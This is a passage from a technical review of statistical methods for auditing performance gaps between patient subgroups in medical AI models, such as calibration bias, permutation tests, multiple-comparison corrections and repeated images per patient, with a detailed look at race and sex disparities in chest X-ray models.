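Both are too high in small samples. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, show this with data on 40,830 people who had a heart attack. They used 8,830 of these people to fit a model that predicts death within 30 days, then evaluated it on random samples from the other 32,000. The table gives the average integrated calibration index over 100 repetitions, in percentage points of risk.

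| Patients in the sample | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Within each repetition the model was the same at every sample size, but its estimated calibration error was three times as large in 500 patients as in 32,000. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have had an estimated error of about 1.2 points in a sample of 500. This happens because chance pushes the observed risk up or down at any given predicted risk, and taking the absolute value makes both kinds of error positive, so they cannot cancel. In one of the paper's illustrations, the estimate averages 2.5 points when the true error is 1 point.

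In an audit, this makes the smaller subgroup look worse calibrated. The corrected column uses the best of the four remedies that Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested. It shrinks all the estimated errors by a single factor, chosen so that the shrunken errors plus sampling noise would average what the evaluator observed. In simulations with perfectly calibrated models, this removed between 52% and 66% of the excess, depending on how they drew the curve. A small subgroup would therefore still look somewhat worse than a large one after this correction.

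### Subgroup AUROCs and the overall AUROC

The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but an evaluator cannot rebuild its overall value from the subgroup values. The overall AUROC covers every pair of one positive and one negative, including pairs whose members come from different subgroups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the breakdown, which for two subgroups a and b is

overall AUROC = w₁ × AUROC(a) + w₂ × AUROC(b) + w₃ × xAUC(a, b) + w₄ × xAUC(b, a)

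Here xAUC(a, b) is the probability that a random positive from group a scores higher than a random negative from group b, and each weight is the share of pairs of that type.

The 2,000-patient example has 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 pairs. Only 900 of them, or 0.25%, consist of two Black patients, while 26.5% pair patients from different groups. The overall AUROC therefore barely reflects how well the model ranks Black patients among themselves.

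A model can also rank patients perfectly within every subgroup and do badly overall. Suppose two subgroups are the same size, half of each is ill, and everyone in one subgroup scores above everyone in the other. Both subgroup AUROCs are 1, but the overall AUROC is 0.75, because half of the pairs of one ill and one healthy patient span the two subgroups, and the model ranks half of those wrongly. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs such cases for any number of groups. It also reports related reversals in real, non-clinical data. In 66 of 595 pairs of methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, one method had the higher AUROC on each of four tasks but the lower AUROC on some mixture of them.

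The overall AUROC can also be higher than the subgroup AUROCs. If two equally large subgroups have prevalences of 10% and 2%, a model that scores patients only by subgroup, with the first scored higher, has an AUROC of 0.5 in each subgroup and 0.68 overall. An evaluator should therefore compare subgroups with each other, never with the overall AUROC. The two xAUC values, or each subgroup's sensitivity and FPR at a shared threshold, will show whether the model's scores are higher in one subgroup.

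### Why the observed gap is too large on average

Even with a suitable measure, the size of an observed gap overstates the true one on average. In the 2,000-patient example, with a true sensitivity of 80% in every group, the gap between White and Black patients has a standard error of 13 points. Sometimes the model looks better for White patients and sometimes for Black patients, and over many test sets these gaps average out at zero. Their sizes do not. For an estimate that follows a normal curve around zero, the average size is the standard error times √(2/π), or about 0.80:

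difference expected by chance = 0.80 × 0.130 = 0.10

An evaluator should expect a gap of about 10 points even from a model with no disparity. With 100 Black positives instead of 10, the expected gap would be 4 points.

If there were a real disparity, with a true sensitivity of 70% for Black patients, the average size of the observed gap would be about 14 points. An observed gap of 12 points is unremarkable with or without a real disparity, so it does little to show whether one exists.

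### Summaries of several subgroups

With more than two subgroups, evaluators often condense the results into one number. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways to do this, including the best value minus the worst, the largest distance from the average, and the variance between subgroups. In simulations of 5,000 people split into five to 150 equally sized subgroups, all six summaries overstated the true disparity, and the excess grew with the number of subgroups.

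The gap between the best and worst subgroups tends to grow with the number of subgroups, even when the model has the same true sensitivity in all of them, because more subgroups make extreme estimates more likely by chance. Suppose that sensitivity is 80% and each subgroup has 50 positive cases. The average gap is about 6 percentage points with two subgroups, 13 with five and 17 with ten. An evaluator who compared two sexes and five racial groups could therefore wrongly conclude that race affects the model's sensitivity more than sex does, when neither affects it.

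Researchers still use such summaries. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) measures fairness by the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup AUROC, but cautions that the size of this difference does not show what caused it. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviews 62 fairness measures and identifies uncertainty quantification as one of the gaps in the field.

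The variance is the easiest summary to correct, because its excess has a simple formula:

average observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The evaluator can estimate each subgroup's sampling variance, which is the square of its standard error, and subtract the average of these from the observed variance. Suppose the results in the 2,000-patient example were as follows.

| Group | Positives flagged | Observed sensitivity | Estimated sampling variance |
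|---|---|---|---|
| White | 136 of 170 | 80% | 0.0009 |
| Black | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.0240 |
| Others | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.0094 |

The variance of the three sensitivities is 0.0108, and the average sampling variance is 0.0114. Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimated true variance of −0.0006. A true variance cannot be negative, so Lum and colleagues replace such results with zero. The best estimate is that chance explains the entire spread, including the 20-point gap between White and Black patients.

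The correction works less well in very small groups. If the model had flagged all ten Black positives, their estimated sampling variance would be zero, and the evaluator would subtract too little. Replacing negative results with zero also pushes the average estimate back up slightly.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails here

The evaluator also needs a confidence interval, because subgroups can differ even when the estimated disparity is zero. The bootstrap is the usual way to compute one, but it gives badly wrong intervals for the variance between subgroups, even with the correction above.

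The trouble is that redrawing adds a second layer of chance. The observed sensitivity already differs from the true one because of who was in the test set, and the redrawn sensitivity differs from the observed one because of who was in the redraw. If a subgroup has n positives and a true sensitivity of s, the total variance of a redrawn sensitivity is

2s(1 − s) / n − s(1 − s) / n²

For the ten Black positives this is 0.030, compared with 0.016 for the original sample. The simple correction removes only one layer. The "double-corrected" estimator of Lum and colleagues instead calculates this larger amount from the redrawn sensitivities in every redraw and subtracts its average over the subgroups.

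They tested the three versions on simulated data with 100 subgroups of about 50 people each. The table shows how often the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

| Subgroup sizes | True performance | No correction | Simple correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
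| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model performed equally well for everyone, the first two methods never once produced an interval that contained the truth.

Lum and colleagues then applied their method to a model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. White people made up 86% of the test set and the smallest racial category 0.9%, while the smallest of eight age groups made up 0.1%. Sensitivity varied between racial groups and between age groups according to the uncorrected intervals, but the double-corrected intervals for both included zero, so the disparities were no longer statistically significant. The uncorrected result was not good evidence of a disparity, because a variance cannot be negative and chance alone makes it positive, so an uncorrected interval will lie above zero in almost any dataset.

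### When only significant gaps are published

Authors and journals may favour significant results, and this selection exaggerates disparities further. With 50 positives in a subgroup, 170 in the comparison group and a sensitivity of about 80%, the gap in sensitivity has a standard error of 6.4 points and must exceed 12.6 points to be significant. If the true gap is 3 points, only about one audit in 13 will find a significant gap, under a normal approximation. These significant gaps will average about 15 points, five times the true gap, and about one in ten will wrongly show worse performance in the group for which the model performs better.

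Statisticians call these type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors. Both shrink as power rises. If the true gap were 18 points, which this test set would detect about 80% of the time, significant results would exaggerate it only a little and almost never have the wrong sign. A literature made up of significant findings from small subgroups is therefore a poor guide to the size of disparities, even if every author did the test correctly.

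### A permutation test, step by step

In a sound test, the evaluator writes down which subgroups to compare, on which measure and at which threshold, before anyone looks at the results. Someone who looks at ten gaps and then tests only the largest has in effect run ten tests. Sutariya and Petersen warn against this practice, known as HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known").

The evaluator next computes the gap between the subgroups. In the results above, the model flagged 136 of 170 White positives (80%) and 6 of 10 Black positives (60%), a gap of 20 percentage points.

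A permutation test shuffles the group labels to estimate how large a gap chance would produce if the model performed equally well in both groups. The model flagged 142 of the 180 White and Black positives. The computer picks ten of the 180 at random, labels them "Black" and the rest "White", calculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap of at least the observed 20 points, in either direction. Here it is 0.22, so chance alone would produce such a gap in over a fifth of test sets like this one.

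Shuffling works well for sensitivity because each positive is either flagged or missed, so two groups with equal sensitivity have the same distribution of results. For other measures, two groups can have equal averages but unequal spreads. Suppose a model outlines the heart on scans, and its average Dice score (the overlap with an expert's outline) is the same in a group of 170 people and a group of ten, but individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 in the large group and 0.10 in the small one. Shuffling mixes the small group's more variable scores with everyone else's, so the shuffled gaps vary too little. They give an estimate of 0.018 for the standard error of the real gap, which is actually 0.032. A test at the 5% level would then report a disparity about 28% of the time when none exists.

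Studentization largely removes this error. The evaluator divides the observed gap by its estimated standard error, and divides the gap in each shuffle by the standard error estimated from that shuffle. The test then compares these ratios instead of the gaps. The correction is approximate and becomes more accurate with more patients. Sutariya and Petersen use it in their toolbox, following a method by DiCiccio and colleagues that works for any performance measure.

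The evaluator can also test the gap by resampling patients with replacement within each group and recalculating the gap each time. These gaps scatter around the observed 20 points, but would scatter around zero if the model performed equally well in both groups, so the evaluator subtracts 20 from each. The share of recentred gaps that are at least 20 points in either direction is again about 0.22. Like the bootstrap interval, this method fails if the model flagged all ten positives or none of them.

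A p-value of 0.22 does not show that the model is free of disparity. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, points out that an audit that finds nothing looks the same whether there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. With ten positives, the subgroup's small size is always a possible explanation.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

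If a model has no disparities, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 40% with 10 independent tests and 64% with 20. An audit of five racial groups on four measures involves 20 tests.

The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg methods both sort the p-values from smallest to largest. For m tests, Holm compares the smallest with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff and counts only the earlier ones as significant. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i / m, finds the largest one that is within its cutoff, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. The cutoffs for five invented p-values are as follows:

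| Subgroup | p-value | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.024 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four subgroups have a significant disparity. Holm leaves A and B, and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves A, B and C.

Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, however the tests are related, so it suits a claim that a model fails a particular group. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported disparities to 5%, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. It is better for searching many subgroups for those that deserve a closer look, where a few false leads do little damage.

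Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power, which is already low for small subgroups. In the 2,000-patient example, the minimum detectable difference between White and Black patients was 36 points. If this is one of five comparisons and has to meet Holm's first cutoff of 0.01, it rises to 44 points. This is a good reason to choose a few important comparisons in advance.

### The meval toolbox

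Sutariya and Petersen built meval to automate most of this procedure. The user supplies a table of the model's predictions, the correct diagnoses and the patients' characteristics, and chooses the measures. The software doesn't need access to the model. It calculates each measure with a confidence interval in every subgroup, runs studentized permutation tests and applies Holm's correction. When it bootstraps an AUROC in a small group, it resamples positives and negatives separately so that every resample contains both. Resamples containing only one of the two apparently distorted the TMED-2 intervals.

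meval also audits combinations of characteristics, where the number of possible comparisons grows fast. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups and 780 possible pairs. To reduce this to 40 tests, meval tests each subgroup once, against what Sutariya and Petersen call its complementary group, the patients who differ from the subgroup on every characteristic that defines it. For women under 25, the complementary group is everyone aged 25 or over who is not a woman.

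Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret. Young men and older women belong to neither side in this example, so the test ignores their data. A significant difference could come from sex, from age or from the combination of the two. If the model does worse for women and better for young people, the two effects might cancel out and the test might find no significant difference. To isolate differences by sex, an evaluator has to test sex on its own or compare women and men of the same age.

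In their skin lesion case, Sutariya and Petersen used the public ISIC 2020 collection to train a network to tell malignant from benign lesions, and held back 20% of the data for the audit. Their finding of no significant AUROC differences, mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence than it sounds. They required p ≤ 0.01 in addition to applying Holm's correction, so subgroups with few malignant lesions had little chance of showing a significant difference. They also found the model very poorly calibrated overall, which neither accuracy nor AUROC would reveal.

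They made sure that no lesion appeared in both training and evaluation data, but they allowed different lesions from the same patient to appear in both and judged this not to be critical for their study. It does affect how far the p-values can be trusted, because ISIC 2020 has about 33,000 images of roughly 2,000 patients, and the paper does not describe keeping each patient's images together when shuffling labels.

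### Several images of the same patient

All the tests above assume independent cases, so several images of one patient distort them too. The divisor used earlier to convert images into independent ones is called the design effect. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between the model's errors on them. Repeated images inflate the variance of an average by the same factor. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. A subgroup with 40 positive images from ten patients then has an effective sample of 40 / 2.5 = 16. At a sensitivity of 80%, the standard error is 10 points, but an evaluator who counts images will calculate 6.3. If the comparison group has the same design effect and the evaluator counts images there too, a test at the 5% level will give a false alarm more than one time in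 five.

Many researchers keep one image per patient, as Weng and colleagues did with their chest X-rays. This is valid but wastes data. In the example, it would leave ten cases and a standard error of 12.6 points, so the extra images are worth keeping if the analysis treats them correctly.

Patients usually differ in how many images they have. The formula still holds if m is the sum of the squared image counts divided by the total number of images, which gives patients with many images more influence. Suppose nine of the ten patients have one image each and the tenth has 31. The total is still 40, but m becomes 970 / 40, or about 24, and the design effect is 12.6. The effective sample size is about three, so an evaluator would do better to average each patient's results and then average over the ten patients.

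The design effect can also differ between the groups in an audit. In the emergency data that Movva and colleagues used, Black patients averaged 2.9 visits and Asian patients 1.6. If the correlation between a patient's visits were 0.5 and all patients within a group had the same number of visits, the design effect would be 1.95 for Black patients and 1.3 for Asian patients. Counting visits as independent would overstate precision for both groups, especially for Black patients.

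An evaluator rarely knows ρ and cannot estimate it well from a handful of patients. Shuffling or redrawing whole patients is simpler. A permutation test shuffles group labels among patients, so all of a patient's images get the same label. A bootstrap draws patients at random and includes every image from each one. The spread of the results then includes the effect of the correlation, whatever its size, though ten patients still give only a rough estimate of that spread.

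## Race and sex disparities in chest X-ray models

Chest X-ray models are the most studied case of subgroup disparities, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of images along with patients' sex, age and sometimes race. Three American collections appear in most of the studies: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Careful tests have confirmed many of the reported gaps in error rates but few of those in AUROC, though the groups were often too small to settle the question.

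### Underdiagnosis at a single threshold

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained a network on each of the three collections and another on all of them together, 707,626 images in total. One of the labels the networks predicted was "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of X-rays with a disease that the model labels "no finding". This is a false positive rate because "no finding" counts as the positive result.

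In MIMIC-CXR, the model missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was even higher for some combinations of these groups, and it was higher for Hispanic women than for White women. Women also had the higher rate in CheXpert. Men had the higher rate in the NIH data, but that hospital admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying.

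The groups with high underdiagnosis had low overdiagnosis, meaning the model less often reported a disease in their healthy X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reasoned that if the model were only noisier for these groups, it would have made more errors of both kinds, and concluded that it was selectively labelling them as healthy. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same pattern for a newer model trained on images and text together. That model's underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

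The confidence intervals in the 2021 study reflect variation across five training runs, all tested on the same patients, so they don't account for chance variation in which patients were included. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) later tested whether one of the study's gaps could be due to chance. Across four groups defined by race and sex in MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate differed by 12.2 points. Chance would produce a gap of about 1.7 points if every image were independent, or about 3.6 points after accounting for repeated images of the same patient. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is disputed.

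### Prevalence, labels and confounding

Two replies appeared in the same journal in 2022. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Bernhardt and colleagues argued that differences in prevalence and label quality between groups complicate any study of underdiagnosis, and Mukherjee and colleagues argued that researchers must account for confounders before attributing a difference to a group. A confounder is something, such as age or hospital, that differs between the groups and also affects the model's errors.

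The underdiagnosis rate depends on which diseases the ill patients have, though not on how many patients are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their models missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), so effusions are probably easier to detect. Patient counts in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) imply that 38% of White patients' abnormal X-rays in the MIMIC-CXR test data show an effusion, compared with 26% of Black patients'. If a model missed 5% of effusions and 28% of all other diseases, regardless of race, its underdiagnosis rate would be 19% for White patients and 22% for Black patients.

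Prevalence can also shift the scores. Networks can often recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, and in MIMIC-CXR 29% of White patients' X-rays and 38% of Black patients' have no finding. A well-calibrated model that recognised race would therefore give a Black patient's X-ray a "no finding" score 0.41 higher on the log-odds scale than a White patient's X-ray with the same signs of disease. If scores follow normal distributions and the AUROC is 0.85, a shift of this size raises the underdiagnosis rate from 19% to 27%. Glocker and colleagues observed rates of 19% for White patients and 25% for Black patients, so prevalence alone could produce a gap this large, although this calculation does not show that it did.

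Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated the point about prevalence in their original paper, arguing that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if a disease is rarer in one group, because ill members of that group still go without care. They also calculated how often a patient whom the model labels healthy is in fact ill. This risk was lower for women than for men, even though the model was more likely to miss disease in women who had it. The risk was also lower for younger patients than for older ones. They attribute this reversal of the underdiagnosis pattern to differences in prevalence.

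The labels are a further problem because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with about half to three fifths of the labels. For collapsed lungs in CheXpert, one agreed with 20% and the other with 40%. In most disputed cases, the written report supported the radiologist, so the software had probably misread it. Such mistakes can create or hide a disparity if they are more common for one group, but the check did not compare groups.

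Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, distinguish three sources of bias in a dataset. A disease can be more common in one group, it can look different in that group, or doctors can label it by different standards. They point out that these sources can be indistinguishable in the data but need different remedies. A significance test can therefore show that a gap exists, but not which of these sources caused it.

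### Test sets matched for age and disease

Glocker and colleagues tried to remove some of the confounding. They trained networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and tested them on both the original test set and a matched version, in which they sampled X-rays with replacement so that the White, Asian and Black groups had equal numbers and similar ages and disease prevalence. The decision threshold gave a false positive rate of 20% over all patients. The table shows the false positive rate in each group before and after matching.

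| Data and label | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, no finding | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | 21% → 21% | 19% → 21% | 16% → 18% |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | 22% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 15% → 16% |

Matching removed the "no finding" gap in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC-CXR. A change in the share of ill patients cannot by itself change a false positive rate, so the improvement presumably came from changes in patients' ages, the mix of diseases or the decision threshold. Much of the gap for pleural effusion remained. The MIMIC-CXR model detected 84% of effusions in White patients and 79% in Black patients, and the gap was still 5 points after matching.

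The matched test sets contain only copies of patients from the original test sets. In CheXpert, the 95% interval for Black patients' "no finding" sensitivity narrowed from 80–88% to 80–82% after matching, apparently because the analysis treated copies as new cases. The published intervals therefore understate the uncertainty in the remaining gaps.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the model trained on CheXpert had the same "no finding" false positive rates as the model trained on MIMIC-CXR, 19% for White patients and 25% for Black patients. They suggest the gap comes from who is in the test set, not from bias the model learned. That is plausible, but the same software generated the labels from both hospitals' reports, so both models could have learned the same bias.

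As mentioned earlier, Sutariya and Petersen found a significant racial gap in specificity but not in AUROC. That result was also for the "no finding" label in MIMIC-CXR. They kept one X-ray per patient, so repeated images cannot explain the gap. The ROC curves for White and Black patients, which plot sensitivity against false positive rate at every threshold, were similar, but the shared threshold fell at different points on them.

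The specificity result is more informative than the AUROC result. The test set has about 35 healthy X-rays per racial group and roughly nine times as many with a disease. Specificity for "no finding" depends only on the diseased X-rays, while the small number of healthy ones limits the precision of the AUROC. When one group is compared with all the others at the 1% level the toolbox uses, the minimum detectable difference is about 9 points for specificity and about 0.18 for an AUROC near 0.80, so the test could easily have missed a moderate AUROC gap.

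### How a shared threshold produces the pattern

Suppose a model's scores follow normal curves in two groups and separate ill from healthy patients equally well in both. However, both ill and healthy patients in group B score on average 0.4 standard deviations higher than those in group A. The developer sets one threshold for both groups, which detects 80% of the ill patients in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
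|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 41% |

Adding the same amount to every score in group B does not change how the model ranks patients within that group, but it puts more of them above the threshold, whether or not they are ill.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this inverse pattern and interpreted it as selective underdiagnosis, but it can also be described as a shift in scores. Ill patients whom the model wrongly clears are harmed under either description. The distinction affects the remedy, because a developer can address a shift by adjusting the threshold, without a model that reads the images better.

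Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues nevertheless object to separate thresholds for each group. Small groups have too few patients to set a threshold accurately, defining groups by several characteristics multiplies the number of thresholds, and racial categories have no clear boundaries. Equalising one error rate can also widen the gap in the other. A 2024 study by Lotter instead set a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which doesn't require knowing the patient's race. For a model trained on MIMIC-CXR, this reduced the racial gap in sensitivity from 7.7 to 4.2 points, but the gap in false positive rate only from 9.2 to 7.9, according to figures compiled by Lotfinia and colleagues.

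The direction of the shift depends on the disease. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on CheXpert images to detect an enlarged heart. It detected 60% of cases in Black patients and 43% in White patients, with specificities of 89% and 94% and almost identical AUROCs. Scores for an enlarged heart were higher in Black patients, while scores for pleural effusion were lower. This fits the prevalence explanation, since the accuracies in the paper imply that an enlarged heart was more common in Black patients than in White patients (roughly 20% against 14%) and effusion was less common.

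### A test of 133 models

These studies each examined one or a few networks. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the pattern is general, using 702,206 images from ten public datasets (six of chest X-rays, three of skin images and one of retinal scans). They took 13 public encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers, and left them unchanged. For each encoder and disease, they fitted a logistic regression that turns the numbers into a score. This produced 133 models, of which 117 read chest X-rays (nine encoders times 13 findings). Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive images in the validation data.

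They measured a disparity as the highest group value minus the lowest. Chance inflates this difference, so they estimated how large it would be if there were no true disparity. To do this, they extended the recentred resampling described earlier to several groups.

1. Calculate the measure in each group on the full test set. Suppose the false positive rates are 28%, 22% and 16%, a gap of 12 points.
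2. Draw as many patients as the test set contains, with replacement, and include all the images of each one. Suppose the rates are now 29%, 20% and 17%.
3. Subtract each group's original rate from its new one. The results are +1, −2 and +1.
4. Take the highest minus the lowest of these changes, here 3 points. This is a gap that chance alone produced, because the subtraction removed the original differences.
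5. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The average of the 1,000 recentred gaps is the difference expected by chance. The p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the observed gap, with one added to both the count and the total so that the p-value is never zero. Lotfinia and colleagues also report a critical value, which is roughly the smallest observed gap that would be significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across models.

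### Pooled data and single hospitals

The next table shows the racial gaps in the 117 chest X-ray models, first for all patients together and then within each of the two hospitals that record race.

| | Both hospitals pooled | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Median AUROC gap | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
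| Models with a significant FPR gap | 117 | 107 | 54 |
| Median FPR gap | 21 points | 12 points | 6 points |
| FPR gap expected by chance | 3 points | 4 points | 3 points |

When results are pooled across hospitals, differences between hospitals can look like differences between races. All 552 Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. Suppose a model had a false positive rate of 15% for everyone in Boston and 35% for everyone at Stanford. The pooled rate would be 15% for Hispanic patients and about 30% for Asian patients, even though race made no difference at either hospital. A real model for detecting collapsed lungs had pooled rates of 11% for Hispanic patients and 34% for Asian patients. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that evaluators usually report results for each hospital separately.

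Hospital differences clearly explain part of the pooled FPR gap, which is much smaller within each hospital. They explain the AUROC gap less convincingly. In MIMIC-CXR, the median AUROC gap was as large as in the pooled data (0.060 against 0.059), but the gap expected by chance rose because a single hospital has fewer patients. Some of the drop from 40 models with significant gaps to none is therefore due to a loss of statistical power.

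The critical values were 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.065 in CheXpert. A true AUROC gap of about 0.08 between racial groups in MIMIC-CXR would have had only a roughly even chance of reaching significance, and less after the correction. The typical observed gap in CheXpert was almost exactly what chance would produce. In MIMIC-CXR it was somewhat larger than chance would produce, which could reflect a modest real gap. Neither null result shows that the AUROCs are equal, as Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge.

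The FPR gaps follow the shared-threshold pattern. In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with 29 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The tendency was weaker in CheXpert, with 48 models against an expected 39. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the typical model had an FPR of 13% and a sensitivity of 50% for Hispanic patients, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients.

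No racial gap in sensitivity was statistically significant within either hospital. Given the size of the gaps, this is not reassuring, because most findings are uncommon and sensitivity is therefore estimated from far fewer images than the false positive rate.

The results for sex were similar. The AUROC gap between women and men was not significant for any model in four of the five datasets that record sex. In the fifth, the Spanish collection PadChest, it was significant for 8 of 54 models. Seven of these detect an enlarged heart, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women than for men. The FPR gap was significant for 93 of 117 models in MIMIC-CXR and 55 in CheXpert, but for none of the 54 in the NIH data.

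### Age, view and insurance

Even within one hospital, groups can differ in age and in how staff take their X-rays. In a frontal X-ray, the beam can pass through the chest from back to front or front to back, and the front-to-back view makes the heart look larger. Bissoto and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.90 on back-to-front views and 0.85 on front-to-back views, a bigger difference than they found between women and men or between White, Black and Asian patients.

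Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups only among patients with the same hospital, X-ray view and age band, then averaged the gaps. The FPR gap was still significant in 88 of the 117 models. The AUROC gap was significant in none, but this adds little evidence because the threshold for significance had risen to 0.143. The groups were so small that only about a quarter of the resamples contained X-rays both with and without the finding for every group.

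Confounding by age probably explains most of the apparent effect of insurance. Within hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly between insurance groups in 59 models, and the FPR differed in 116. However, patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the X-rays in the Medicare group (US public insurance mainly for older people) and about 30% in the other two groups. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, no AUROC gap remained significant, and only 18 FPR gaps did. The median FPR gap in this comparison was 6.3 points, barely above the 5.4 expected by chance.

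The AUROC gap between age bands was significant within hospitals in 64 models, so for many findings the models rank patients less well at some ages, and changing the threshold would not correct that.

### What happens when evaluators count images

To check their method, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race among patients 100 times, giving all of a patient's images the same label. Any remaining gap was due to chance, so a sound test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 5% of the shuffles. They compared patient resampling with a simpler test that treats every image as independent.

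| Measure | Resampling patients | Counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 52.0% |

An evaluator who treats each image as independent would report a racial gap in false positive rates about half the time even if race had no effect. For these models, the gap expected by chance was typically 2.1 times as large when calculated by resampling patients as when calculated from image counts. This corresponds to a design effect of about 4.4, so 1,000 images carried about as much information on false positives as 230 independent images.

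The researchers also added random noise to the model's scores for one shuffled group to make it perform worse for that group. Even with patients from both hospitals pooled, patient resampling detected the resulting AUROC gap only 64% of the time when the gap was typically 0.078, and 25% of the time when it was typically 0.042. This is direct evidence that the method often misses AUROC gaps that might matter to patients.

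### Nine published studies tested again

Lotfinia and colleagues gathered 22 published medical imaging studies that reported results by patient group. Nine reported enough data to test the gaps between groups for significance, using counts because patient identifiers were unavailable. Of 34 AUROC gaps, one was significant, a gap of 0.014 between women and men in MIMIC-CXR, and it was not significant under a more cautious estimate of the standard error. Of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate, 36 were significant. Of these 36, 21 came from chest X-rays, and 16 of those remained significant after the researchers widened the chance distribution to allow for repeated images.

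The contrast between 1 of 34 and 36 of 49 is weaker than it looks. Twenty of the 34 AUROC gaps come from one study of abdominal scans. That study tested ten versions of one model on the same patients, and its smallest age group had only 75 people. Six more come from a study of skin images, in which AUROC gaps of up to 0.15 between light and dark skin were not significant. Most of the gaps in sensitivity and FPR come from other studies.

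Only two studies report both AUROC and sensitivity or FPR. In the chest X-ray study by Glocker and colleagues, none of the four racial gaps in AUROC was significant, but seven of the eight gaps in sensitivity or FPR were. Four of the eight were significant after allowing for repeated images. In the skin study, none of the six gaps in AUROC was significant, compared with seven of the twelve in sensitivity or FPR. This pattern matches the overall totals but rests on much less evidence.

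The main study's skin and retinal models showed no significant gap by skin type, race or ethnicity in any measure, including error rates. The typical AUROC gap would have had to reach 0.074 to 0.097 to be significant, so the study could not have detected a small one.

### Balancing race in pretraining

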